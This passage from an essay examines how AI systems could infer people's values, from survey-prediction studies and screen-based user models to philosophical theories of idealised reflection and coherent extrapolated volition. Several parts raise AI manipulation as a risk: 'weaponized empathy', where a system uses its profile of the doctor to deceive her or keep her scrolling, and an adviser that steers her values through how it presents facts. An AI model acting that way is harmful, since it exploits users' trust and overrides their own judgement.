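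The inference is even harder if Ruth Chang is right. She argues that when people's reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason to prefer it. If the doctor did this, an AI that read her mind the day before she chose the clinic would have found no preference for it. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) also considers whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on.

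### The earlier or the later self

A choice can show only what a person valued when she made it. The choice may have changed her since, and an assistant has to serve the person she is now. Derek Parfit gives the example of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals, and he asks his wife to regard him as dead if it does. If an assistant met him at sixty, when he was content with his estates, it would have to decide whether his earlier request still counts.

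Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose that before the move the doctor scores the hospital at 7 and the clinic at 6. If she stays in the city, her later self will score the hospital at 8, and if she moves, her later self will score the clinic at 9. With equal weights, each option averages 7.5. Moving is better if her later self gets more than half the weight, and staying is better if it gets less. The scores don't determine the weights, so choosing them is a normative assumption. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future self like a stranger and assumes one can compare the scores of two selves with different values.

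People tend to grow into the lives they have, so their later approval can be weak evidence that a choice was right for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges as ways to make people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew objects that this test fails when a nudge might change the values a person judges by. An AI that talked the doctor into moving might point to her satisfaction five years later, but she might have been just as satisfied if it had talked her into staying.

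How serious this problem is depends on how much people's values change. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the next. The researchers concluded that people underestimate how much they will change. But they were comparing some people's memories with other people's forecasts, so the gap could also arise if people exaggerate how much they have changed. A survey that had followed the same individuals for about a decade suggested that people do underestimate future changes in their personality, but the researchers had no such check for values.

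In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Anat Bardi and colleagues followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain over time. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation soon after they entered it, which suggests that they had chosen it partly because of those values. The migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed the clearest signs of adapting their values afterwards. These are patterns across groups, so they do not show what happened to any one person. But they suggest that a choice of career usually reflects some of the values a person already had, and that an observer should be more cautious about inferring those earlier values when the choice changed almost everything else in the person's life.

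### What would make a life choice informative

An observer may infer from the doctor's move alone that something about the clinic probably seemed worth what she gave up for it at the time, given the other jobs she knew she could have. The observer needs other evidence to learn what that was and whether she still wants it.

The alternatives she rejected are especially useful evidence. Suppose that after the move the AI is 67% confident that she ranks purpose above comfort. It then learns that she turned down a private practice in the same village that offered better pay and shorter hours. It estimates that she would do this with probability 0.5 if she ranks purpose above comfort and 0.1 if she doesn't, so its confidence rises from 67% to 91%. This choice is stronger evidence than the move because both jobs were in the same village. A cheap house or a dislike of the city could explain the move,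 but not her choice of the clinic over the practice.

Her reasons help too, particularly those she gave before she moved, such as in a letter to her sister that spring. Reasons she gave later are more likely to be a story she invented to make sense of her life. The AI can also check her reasons against what she did next. If she said she wanted to know the same patients for years, and later refused a promotion that would have taken her away from them, she probably meant it. If she accepted it without hesitation, being tired of the city might explain the move better than she now believes.

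If she is glad of the choice years later, that is only weak evidence that she ranks purpose above comfort. Suppose 90% of doctors who rank purpose above comfort end up glad that they moved, and so do 80% of the others, because most people settle in. Then learning that she is glad would raise the AI's estimate that she puts purpose first only from 67% to 69%. Regret would be stronger evidence, since it is twice as common among doctors who put comfort first. If she said she wished she had stayed at the hospital, the estimate would fall to 50%, where it was before the AI saw her move.

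## How well do current AI systems infer a person's values, and how much must they know?

Most current systems don't use calculations like these, which require someone to supply the probabilities. Instead, researchers give a large language model a record of what a person has said or done and ask it to answer questions as that person would, or to describe what they want. Such a system might predict that the doctor will say she wants to read more, and that she will spend tonight on her phone. Even if both predictions were right, we still wouldn't know which of the two she would stand by after a week of thinking.

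### Predicting what people say

An interview can help a model predict how someone will answer a survey. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads each transcript and predicts that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects like politics, religion and family. The researchers left out questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

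| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Her interview and those answers together | 72.8% |
| Her own answers, compared two weeks apart | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study reported accuracy as a share of people's own consistency, and reached 85%. That scoring is generous, because on the current figures always guessing the most common answer would reach 75%. Such guessing falls 20.2 points short of people's own consistency, and a stricter measure is how much of that gap the model closes. With interviews and surveys together, it closes 13.5 points, or about two thirds.

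Part of this success has little to do with values. Participants directly state the answer to about one question in ten during the interview, and give the model some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

Predictions get worse when the questions are less like the material given to the model. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. They published the answers so that others could build "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and gave their twins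 the same questions.

The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, religion and politics, scored 0.746. The twins' hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what the demographic facts provided.

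The personal answers did help a little in telling people apart. The correlation across participants between twins' and humans' responses averaged about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographics alone. A model can be fairly accurate without telling people apart at all. For example, if three people answer 4, 5 and 6 out of 7, a model that guesses 5 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.89.

Peng and colleagues also criticised the earlier version of the interview study because its data were not public and outsiders could not check how far the test questions differed from the transcripts. In the current version, Park and colleagues partly address this by comparing each simulated person with a generic one that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one more often than with the real person (75% versus 61%). Simulations based on interviews and surveys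 agreed with the real person more often (73% versus 64%).

Detailed information about a person can make a model's answers more specific to that person, at least on attitudes close to those they have already described. The weaker results on new topics matter more for inferring values, because an assistant would be most useful in situations the person has not discussed.

### Predicting what people do

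Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The interviews and surveys did not improve the model's predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so their behaviour was more predictable than the model's results suggested.

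The model predicted that people would choose what earned them the most money more often than they did. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves, but not how that self-image affects what they do when money or reputation is at stake. A model that had interviewed the doctor about her evenings could make a similar mistake by predicting that she will read tonight.

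Predicting behaviour from earlier behaviour avoids this problem. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict what a particular user will do next on a device. Its training data cover a month of phone use by 20 people, with about 90 hours and 18,000 actions per person. A system that predicted the doctor perfectly could forecast when she would open the videos and which one she would fall asleep watching. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it still could not use her behaviour alone to distinguish her values from her mistakes.

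A model can also infer someone's values correctly and still fail to predict their behaviour. A man might sincerely value generosity, but keep all the money in the game and be ashamed of it the next day. A model that predicted he would share the money would be wrong about his choice but possibly right about his values.

### Inferring motives from a screen

Other systems try to describe a person instead of imitating them. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads emails or screenshots and writes propositions about the user, each with a confidence score. As new evidence arrives, the system looks up related propositions and revises them. From a wedding invitation, it may infer with certainty that the user is invited, and with less confidence that they need to rent a suit.

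Eighteen people rated the propositions the system had inferred from their recent email as about 76% accurate on average, and 100% accurate where its confidence was highest. This is useful for an assistant, but many of the propositions concern facts and immediate needs, such as whether someone needs a suit for a wedding. People know such things about themselves, but they may be much less sure of their motives, such as why they agreed to go to the wedding.

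Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer such reasons in *Behavior Latticing*. Their system groups observations that recur or seem to conflict, and asks a language model what motive could explain each group. It then groups those motives and repeats the process to find broader ones. The same observation can support several explanations. If someone spends the day on administrative tasks and has just volunteered for more, she may tend to take on too much. But if she also has important work unfinished, she may be doing the tasks to put it off.

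Participants rated these explanations 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for propositions from the general user model. For accuracy, the explanations scored 1.30 and the propositions 1.72. Zhao and colleagues say they gained depth without sacrificing accuracy, but the explanations' lower average accuracy suggests there may be some trade-off. In their example, an observer can easily see that Amy uses a particular program to write her papers, but it is much harder to establish that she prefers it because it makes her feel like a serious academic.

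Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, go further and try to infer people's long-term goals. Their system, Tempo, took screenshots of 14 people's computers for a week. It combines clicks and searches into short actions, groups these into recurring activities, and then infers the lasting goals those activities serve. One of the researchers tried it late at night while browsing a service for monitoring his family's health. An assistant that wasn't given his inferred goals suggested comparing products. With them, it connected the browsing to his wish to stay close to his parents abroad, and suggested that he set aside half an hour to finish and then send them an update.

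Participants rated 80% of Tempo's goals positively for accuracy, and 79% of the goals from a version that skipped the intermediate steps. But they rated that version's list much lower than Tempo's on whether it reflected what mattered to them, and complained that some of its goals were just things they happened to do, such as watching YouTube. A goal can therefore accurately describe someone's week without being important to them.

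Tempo also works better when people tell it about themselves. Before the week began, participants answered twelve questions about their roles, stresses and priorities. With these answers, 87% of the goals got a positive rating for matching the person's priorities, compared with 73% without them. But the answers also misled the system. One participant had to point out that he was not changing careers to become a software engineer, and another thought Tempo had read too much into mundane actions because of her answers.

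Sapkota and colleagues do not expect better models to remove all such errors. In their example, someone who researches schools and house prices in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where she no longer belongs. They argue that more data cannot always show which motive is right, so Tempo lets users rewrite, merge or delete the goals it infers, and treats their corrections as fixed from then on.

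### Inferring values from conversation

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) directly tested whether a model could identify people's values. Twenty people chatted with Day, a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, for about three weeks on average. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire, rating 57 statements from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The statements measure 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A model then read the chats and filled in the same questionnaire on each person's behalf.

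The model's ratings matched people's own exactly about 30% of the time and came within one point about 64% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who always guessed 4 would come within one point half the time if answers were spread evenly from 1 to 6. The correlation was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the one based on the model's.

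Several errors came from topics people had not discussed. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. For another participant, it correctly inferred a 5 from his interest in strategy games, law school and the risks of AI. A man who rated care for nature at 6 got a 2, and thought the model should have connected this value with his remarks about meditation.

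It is not always clear that the model was wrong. One woman gave nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2 for her. She found the model's rating fair because she did little to protect nature. She may have learned something about her priorities, or she may have just judged her values by her actions, the same inference that makes the phone seem more important to the doctor than it is.

The questionnaire was an imperfect standard too. One participant realised she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers near the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. It records the values people state at one moment, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the model had identified the values participants would hold after thinking them over.

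### Why agreement is weak evidence

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Their opinion is some evidence, because people know things about themselves that no questionnaire covers. But people also readily accept vague or flattering descriptions as specifically true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in the 1940s by giving all his students the same personality profile. The students thought their profiles were individual and rated them as very accurate.

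Yun and colleagues came close to testing this by having a model answer questions about wealth, community and personal matters in each participant's name, using one of several sources of information. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing its source. Answers based on their chats scored 77% of the maximum, and those based on their questionnaires scored 73%. Answers based on random values still scored 51%, partly because some people found them pleasant and general enough to fit anyone. Those based on the opposite of their values scored 35%.

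People clearly preferred answers based on their own information, so the Barnum effect doesn't explain everything. But the 77% exaggerates how much the model had learned about them, since the figure for answers that had nothing to do with them was only a third lower. The ratings also combined content and style, so a participant could recognise her own slang and give a high score to an opinion she did not hold.

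Tempo's participants faced no comparable test. They rated three sets of goals, all from their own screens, so we don't know how many goals inferred from a stranger's week they would have accepted. Researchers could find out by mixing in a few. Participants also answered questions beforehand. If someone writes that she wants more time for her family, and a week later the system lists family as one of her goals, she will probably recognise herself, but the system may only be repeating what she told it.

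A persuasive explanation can also change the opinion researchers use to check it. The man with the low score for national security read the model's reasoning and started to agree that he never really thought about the subject. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants immediately revised their view of themselves. The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. These participants may have discovered something true, but their agreement doesn't independently confirm the model's explanation.

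Better questionnaires about the experience would not solve this. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that the study with Day offers a way to explore people's perceptions, not a validated scale for measuring them. It proposes separate ratings for whether a system seems to understand what matters to its user and whether its actions reflect this. Separating them is useful because an assistant could describe the doctor perfectly and still fill her evenings with videos, but both ratings measure how the system appears to her.

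A more direct test would ask a model to predict what someone will conclude after careful thought, focusing on cases where she changes her mind. Suppose the doctor rates reading at 6 today and at 3 after her quiet week. A model that predicted 6 would match her questionnaire but fail this test. She would have to finish thinking before seeing the prediction. Even then, the test would cover only the reflection she actually did, and researchers would have to decide how much was enough.

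### How much the systems record

One objection to having an AI infer people's values is that it would have to know more about them than most would find comfortable. Current systems do record a lot, but the amount depends little on how deep an inference they attempt.

| System | What it tries to infer | Information about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, personality and choices in games | A two-hour interview of about 6,500 words, and survey answers |
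| Peng and colleagues | Answers in new studies | Answers to over 500 questions |
| Yun and colleagues | 19 values | About 159 chat messages |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Facts, beliefs and preferences | Recent email, or five days of screen use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Motives | At least four days of screen use |
| Sapkota and colleagues | Long-term goals | A week of screenshots, typically about 1,500, and twelve written answers |
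| *Learning Next Action Predictors* | The next action | A month of phone use |

Researchers used far more data to predict someone's next tap than to propose her goals in life, partly because a prediction about the next tap can be proved wrong within seconds, while a plausible life goal is hard to refute. The table shows how much information researchers used to produce an inference. They may need much more to establish that it is correct.

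AI systems can predict a person's survey answers from fairly little information about them. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics alone. Replacing people's own words with a summary reduced accuracy even less. However, data from other people were a poor substitute for information about the person. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2% when it also had the person's interview and surveys, but only 62.2% when it had just their demographics.

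If a short conversation is enough to predict many of a person's attitudes, an assistant does not need to watch her all day, but a company could also infer things she never meant to reveal. Yun and colleagues cite work by Robin Staab and others, who found that language models could infer sensitive personal details from ordinary text almost as well as people could, at a fraction of the cost. The participants in Yun's study had chatted about taxes, dinners and boring jobs. One said that Day had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background, and 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

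Such profiles can also make manipulation easier. The researchers use the term "weaponized empathy" for a system that uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect her. An AI whose profile of the doctor showed how much she cared about her sister could protect the sisters' conversations, or it could mention the sister to keep the doctor scrolling.

An AI might need exactly the information the doctor would least like to share in order to identify her considered values. Her total phone time doesn't show whether she was reading her sister's messages or watching strangers' videos. The AI would have to see which app she was using, and perhaps read the messages to learn why she would not give them up. If the messages are mostly about their mother's illness, the AI would interpret the doctor's evenings very differently, but it would also have learned about the illness.

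### Local processing and consent

Keeping the data on a person's own device reduces the number of people who can see it, but not how much the system records. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an assistant that is meant to run locally. It receives screenshots from before and after a user's actions and a list of what she typed, clicked or scrolled. It also keeps summaries of her earlier activities and a record of which suggestions she accepted, dismissed or ignored. Anyone who got into her computer would find a detailed account of her life in one place.

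Current systems that sound local also often process data away from the user's device. Shaikh and colleagues designed their user model to run on a powerful enough personal device, but ran their own version on secure servers. Tempo stored its screenshots on participants' laptops but sent them to Google's cloud for a model to interpret. The university had an agreement that prohibited Google from training on them, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. These are real protections, but users have to trust everyone involved to keep to them.

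Tempo also filters what it records. A program on the laptop deletes screenshots that contain details such as credit card numbers or health record identifiers. Another check tries to predict what else the user would not want included. For example, it might block a banking page if the system has no record of her sharing financial information. To protect her privacy, the system therefore has to infer one of her values, which it does from her past behaviour. This inference can be wrong, since someone who once emailed a bank statement to her accountant may not want an assistant to read all her other statements.

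Consent makes observation more acceptable, and all these participants had agreed to it. But they could foresee what the systems would record more easily than what the systems would infer. Several people who chatted with Day felt exposed when they saw their own remarks arranged on a map of topics. The doctor can consent only for herself. Her sister has not agreed to let an AI read her messages, and the patients have not agreed to let it see their records on the clinic's screen.

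Filters and consent also weaken the inference. If the doctor excludes everything from the clinic, the AI loses most of the evidence about why she moved there. Tempo's goals leaned too much towards work, probably because people used their computers more for work than for the rest of their lives. Excluding the clinic would make the doctor's inferred goals lean too little towards work.

### Behaving differently while observed

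The doctor may also behave differently when she knows an AI is recording her. If she picks up the novel because she would be embarrassed to have another hour of videos on file, the AI may conclude that she values reading. Her choice might instead show that she wants to look like a reader, or that being watched gives her the self-control she usually lacks. Sapkota and colleagues hid Tempo's conclusions from participants during the week, so they couldn't influence what people did, but participants still knew that the program was taking screenshots.

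Seeing a description of oneself can have a similar effect. One participant noticed that the model's imitation of him began sentences with filler words, as he did, and decided to stop using them that way. Showing people a description of themselves may therefore make it outdated, or may make it come true if, for example, someone who reads that she is dedicated to her family starts to act accordingly.

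Letting people switch off the recording also distorts what the AI sees, because they are likely to do so to hide what they are doing. Suppose the doctor scrolls on her phone on 285 nights out of 300 and reads her novel on the other 15. If she pauses the recording on 270 of the nights when she scrolls, the AI will see 15 nights of each. It would conclude that she is torn between the two unless it treated the missing nights as evidence, which would mean guessing at what she had asked it not to see.

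## What is idealised reflection, and why is it used to define values?

Suppose the doctor never pauses the recording, and an AI correctly works out everything she now wants. It could still serve her badly, because some of what she wants would disappoint her, and she has never thought of some things she would love. Philosophers of well-being have long known about this problem. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love the taste if he tried it.

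The usual response is to ask what a person would want if she knew more or thought better. Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for her, and they usually mean the desires she would have after such reflection. On their view, the clinic is good for the doctor because she would want it after reflecting, and nothing else about the clinic would make it good for her without that idealised preference. This is a stronger claim than saying that reflection is a good way to find out what is good for her.

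### Mistakes about means and other mistakes

Idealising is most attractive when someone is plainly making a mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. He wants what is in the glass only as a means to his drink. Telling him the truth would help him get what he wanted all along, and it wouldn't require a theory of his deeper values.

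Other mistakes can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose the doctor prefers the clinic to the hospital, the hospital to a research post, and the research post to the clinic. If she would pay $100 for each move to a job she prefers, three moves would bring her back to where she started, $300 poorer. She would presumably revise her preferences once she noticed. But reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the circle, and each reversal would put a different job at the top. Learning more about the jobs might help her choose, but it might also leave all three preferences unchanged.

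Weakness of will need not involve ignorance either. The doctor picks up her phone at bedtime knowing how she will feel in the morning, though she would choose the novel if she were calm and rested. An AI that treats the rested choice as her real one sides with one of her wishes against another.

Of these three, only the man with the petrol is clearly mistaken about means. Sobel considers the view that letting information show a person how to achieve her existing aims is very different from letting it change those aims. An AI needs to know the facts and what the person is trying to achieve in order to correct a mistake about means, but resolving circular preferences or weakness of will requires someone to decide which of her conflicting wishes should count. The main accounts of idealised reflection differ partly in how much of this they try to settle.

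### From the ideal observer to the informed adviser

Roderick Firth proposed in an influential 1952 article, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no personal interests or passions that could sway the verdict, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define what is right using an observer who already knows what is right.

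Firth's observer would be a poor guide to the doctor's own values. It is impartial, so it would have no special concern for her sister, and it would give her the same verdict it would give anyone else in her position. Philosophers who wanted to define what is good for a particular person therefore idealised that person instead, in theories called full-information accounts.

In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, as Velleman (1988) explains it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a thing is good if it is rational to desire, and a desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, she repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that might affect the desire. The information comes from the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and nobody tells her what she ought to value. Suppose the doctor dislikes the hospital because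 a bully once ran her department. If her dislike fades as she repeatedly reminds herself that he has retired, it was irrational; otherwise it is rational. Because the test depends only on whether a desire survives, a desire that other people find pointless could pass.

Because Brandt restricts the evidence to the science of the day, his definition could count a woman's desire to smoke in 1930 as rational. She could have pictured all the available evidence and still wanted to smoke, because nobody had yet shown how dangerous it was. The same desire might not survive the evidence available now. Don Loeb, in a 1995 article that Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises, objects that the restriction makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. But without it, nobody could carry out Brandt's treatment, since it would require facts that nobody has discovered.

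Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids a different problem, which arises if the doctor wants to read a detective novel to find out who the murderer is. A fully informed version of her would already know, and might not want to read it. Railton therefore asks what this informed self would want the actual doctor to want, given her situation. As an adviser, the informed self could recommend the novel because the doctor doesn't know the ending. Railton also requires the adviser to reason without error and choose effective means to its ends.

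Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser cannot want the doctor to have a desire that would be irrational for her. There must be some way for her to acquire the desire rationally, so what the adviser can recommend depends on what it could reliably convey to her. For example, the adviser may know that she would come to love beekeeping, but it can't reasonably want her to want to keep bees if nothing it could tell her would give her a reason to want this.

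David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel points out that Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. The doctor would need to accurately imagine a winter of night calls in the village, but she would not need to know the clinic's electricity bill. People already do something similar when they spend a weekend in a town before deciding whether to live there.

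### A version written for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up longer together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid writing a list of human values by hand, and to avoid making the moral opinions of one generation, or of a few programmers, permanent.

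CEV combines the wishes of all humanity, but it starts by extrapolating the wishes of individuals. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the AI knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. This is another mistake about means, and Fred would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was.

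Yudkowsky also considers extrapolations that go much further. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would not understand it. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes, and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself. The distance would be short if the doctor's extrapolated self wanted her to have a quieter phone, but long if it wanted her to have something no human language has a word for. In the second case, she would have no way to check whether the AI had made a mistake.

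CEV also changes the person more than the earlier accounts do. Brandt and Lewis mainly improve what a person knows or imagines. Yudkowsky would make her think faster and change her character in ways she wishes for. If the doctor wishes she had more self-control at bedtime, her extrapolated self would have it. This deals with weakness of will, but only by giving her wishes about herself priority over her other wishes.

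Yudkowsky soon regarded the details of his 2004 text as outdated, and he warned readers not to mistake CEV for a practical plan. He later wrote that it was too complicated and indirect for the first advanced AI. He thought it might suit a later system, once developers were confident they could make an AI pursue a complex goal as intended. These reservations are more about when to use CEV than about whether it correctly describes what people value.

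### Could one mind compare every life?

Full-information accounts assume that a person could become fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this assumption makes the approach unworkable. His argument, which *Against utilitarianism* sets out step by step, starts from the fact that an adviser would have to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. A description would not be enough, for the reason Paul gives about parenthood, so the adviser would have to live each life.

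If she lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't learn what her next one would have been like as her first. Likewise, if the doctor has already lived through nine other careers, she won't experience her first year in the village as a newcomer would.

In another version, she forgets each life before she starts the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life then feels as it should while she is living it. But the adviser ends up remembering many periods in which she judged things differently. As a village doctor she may have thought hospital work cold, and as a hospital doctor she may have thought village work dull. Living both lives doesn't give her a way to weigh these judgements. Sobel also argues that people value things as they do partly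 because their experience is limited, so removing the limits may destroy the capacity that the theory relies on.

Connie Rosati (1995) raises a related problem about personality. A person may need to be cautious to appreciate one life and reckless to appreciate another, and nobody can be both at once. If the adviser changes character to appreciate each life, it is unclear why the doctor should accept her judgement. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the article, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived ten thousand lives might no longer care about anything that matters to the doctor.

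Rosati also thinks these accounts leave too little room for questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify someone with her present motives. The doctor may be cautious but wish she were bolder. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of her motives, so an adviser can take them into account. This reply seems right for someone with a settled ideal, but it helps less if the doctor is unsure whether to become bolder, since that is one of the questions she would want reflection to answer.

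The most common reply to Sobel is that he expects too much. *Against utilitarianism* identifies his crucial premise as the requirement that the adviser never err. Gwern objects that no moral theory could meet this requirement, since anyone can invent a situation that the theory's followers would misjudge. He imagines a bomb whose detonation depends on a mathematical question that no procedure can answer. Imperfect judgement should be as acceptable in an ideal adviser as it is in other moral theories. Mark Murphy similarly suggests that a theory that requires the adviser to know less might escape the objection.

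Two other replies concern how the adviser would compare lives. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing them in pairs, using a scoring system to deal with ties and circular rankings, and accepting some imprecision. People can't rank ice-cream flavours precisely, but they still have favourites. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of each life. He thinks that knowing facts about a life can be enough to assess it, and that knowing what it feels like adds little. If Tupa is right, the problem of the first kiss disappears, but Lewis also loses much of his reason for requiring vivid imagination.

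A reader of *Against utilitarianism* thought the objection that "you can't judge lives" was absurd. The reader had no trouble saying that Alice's day reading a good book was better than Bob's day being beaten up by angry baboons. Gwern answered that easy cases prove little. Anyone can see that some computer programs will eventually stop, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether every program will. The reader replied that people who hear "you can't judge lives" would not take it to mean only that some possible comparison is too hard.

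They were partly arguing about different claims. Sobel can accept that people can compare Alice's day with Bob's, and an AI that serves the doctor does not need to rank every possible life. It matters more which comparisons are hard. Comparing two evenings requires little of the experience that Sobel thinks nobody could combine, but comparing two careers that would each have made the doctor a different person requires a lot. His argument is therefore most troublesome for the decisions people would most want help with.

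Whether an imperfect adviser is good enough also depends on what the adviser is for. If the doctor's values exist independently of the adviser, a rough adviser can still provide useful evidence about them. But a subjectivist says that the adviser's verdict makes something good for her. If two equally rough advisers disagree about the clinic, the subjectivist can't simply call one of them inaccurate. It is then uncertain what she values according to the theory.

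### How the adviser learns the facts

Velleman's objection to Brandt's definition applies even if one mind could hold all the relevant information. The same facts can be represented in different ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Suppose the hospital could save three more of the doctor's patients in every hundred. She could read that figure in a table or watch a film about the three families. Both are accurate, but the film is much more likely to make her want to go back. Brandt asks for vivid representation, but the doctor could also watch a vivid film about the ninety-seven patients for whom her move made no difference.

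Loeb raises a similar concern about full-information accounts in general. If the result depends on how or in what order a person learns things, the facts alone do not determine what she would want. An AI that idealised the doctor would have to choose how to present the facts to her, and it could steer the result without telling her anything false.

An example in Sobel's 2009 article suggests a partial reply, though he uses it for another purpose. Someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between samples, taste them when equally hungry, and vary the order so that that morning's toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. These precautions remove effects of presentation so that she can experience each flavour as it would really taste to her. Similarly, an adviser could reject any presentation that gives a false impression of what an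 option would be like.

This works well for the doctor's own experiences. A film that showed the village only in June would mislead her about living there, so the adviser should add November. The right presentation for the three patients is much less clear. The table and the film are both accurate about what would happen to them, but the adviser must still decide how strongly their fate should move her. That requires knowing how much weight she gives to other people's lives, which is one of the things the reflection was supposed to establish.

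### The watch and the ice cream

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would apply even if every practical difficulty disappeared. He points out that people often have good reason to improve how they find something out. Someone who wants to know the time might change her watch's battery or have the mechanism cleaned, because the time does not depend on her watch and a better watch shows it more reliably. But if her watch's reading determined what time it was, she would have no reason to repair it, because whatever it showed would be right.

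Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the second position, because they say that the doctor's desires make things good for her rather than merely detect what is good. If so, the desires she has when tired and ill-informed should make things good for her just as well as improved ones. If subjectivists reply that informed desires are more reliable, they seem to admit that there is an independent truth for desires to be reliable about.

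Enoch considers several other ways to justify idealising. One is that idealising gives more plausible answers, such as that the woman should not marry her sweetheart. He replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another, suggested by Lewis, is that people already trust their desires more when they understand the options better. Enoch answers that they do so because they ordinarily assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things really are better than others and that understanding helps them see which. He concedes that his argument leaves room for subjectivists who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that many of the best-known defenders of idealising are subjectivists of this kind, which makes Enoch's conclusion less damaging than it first seems.

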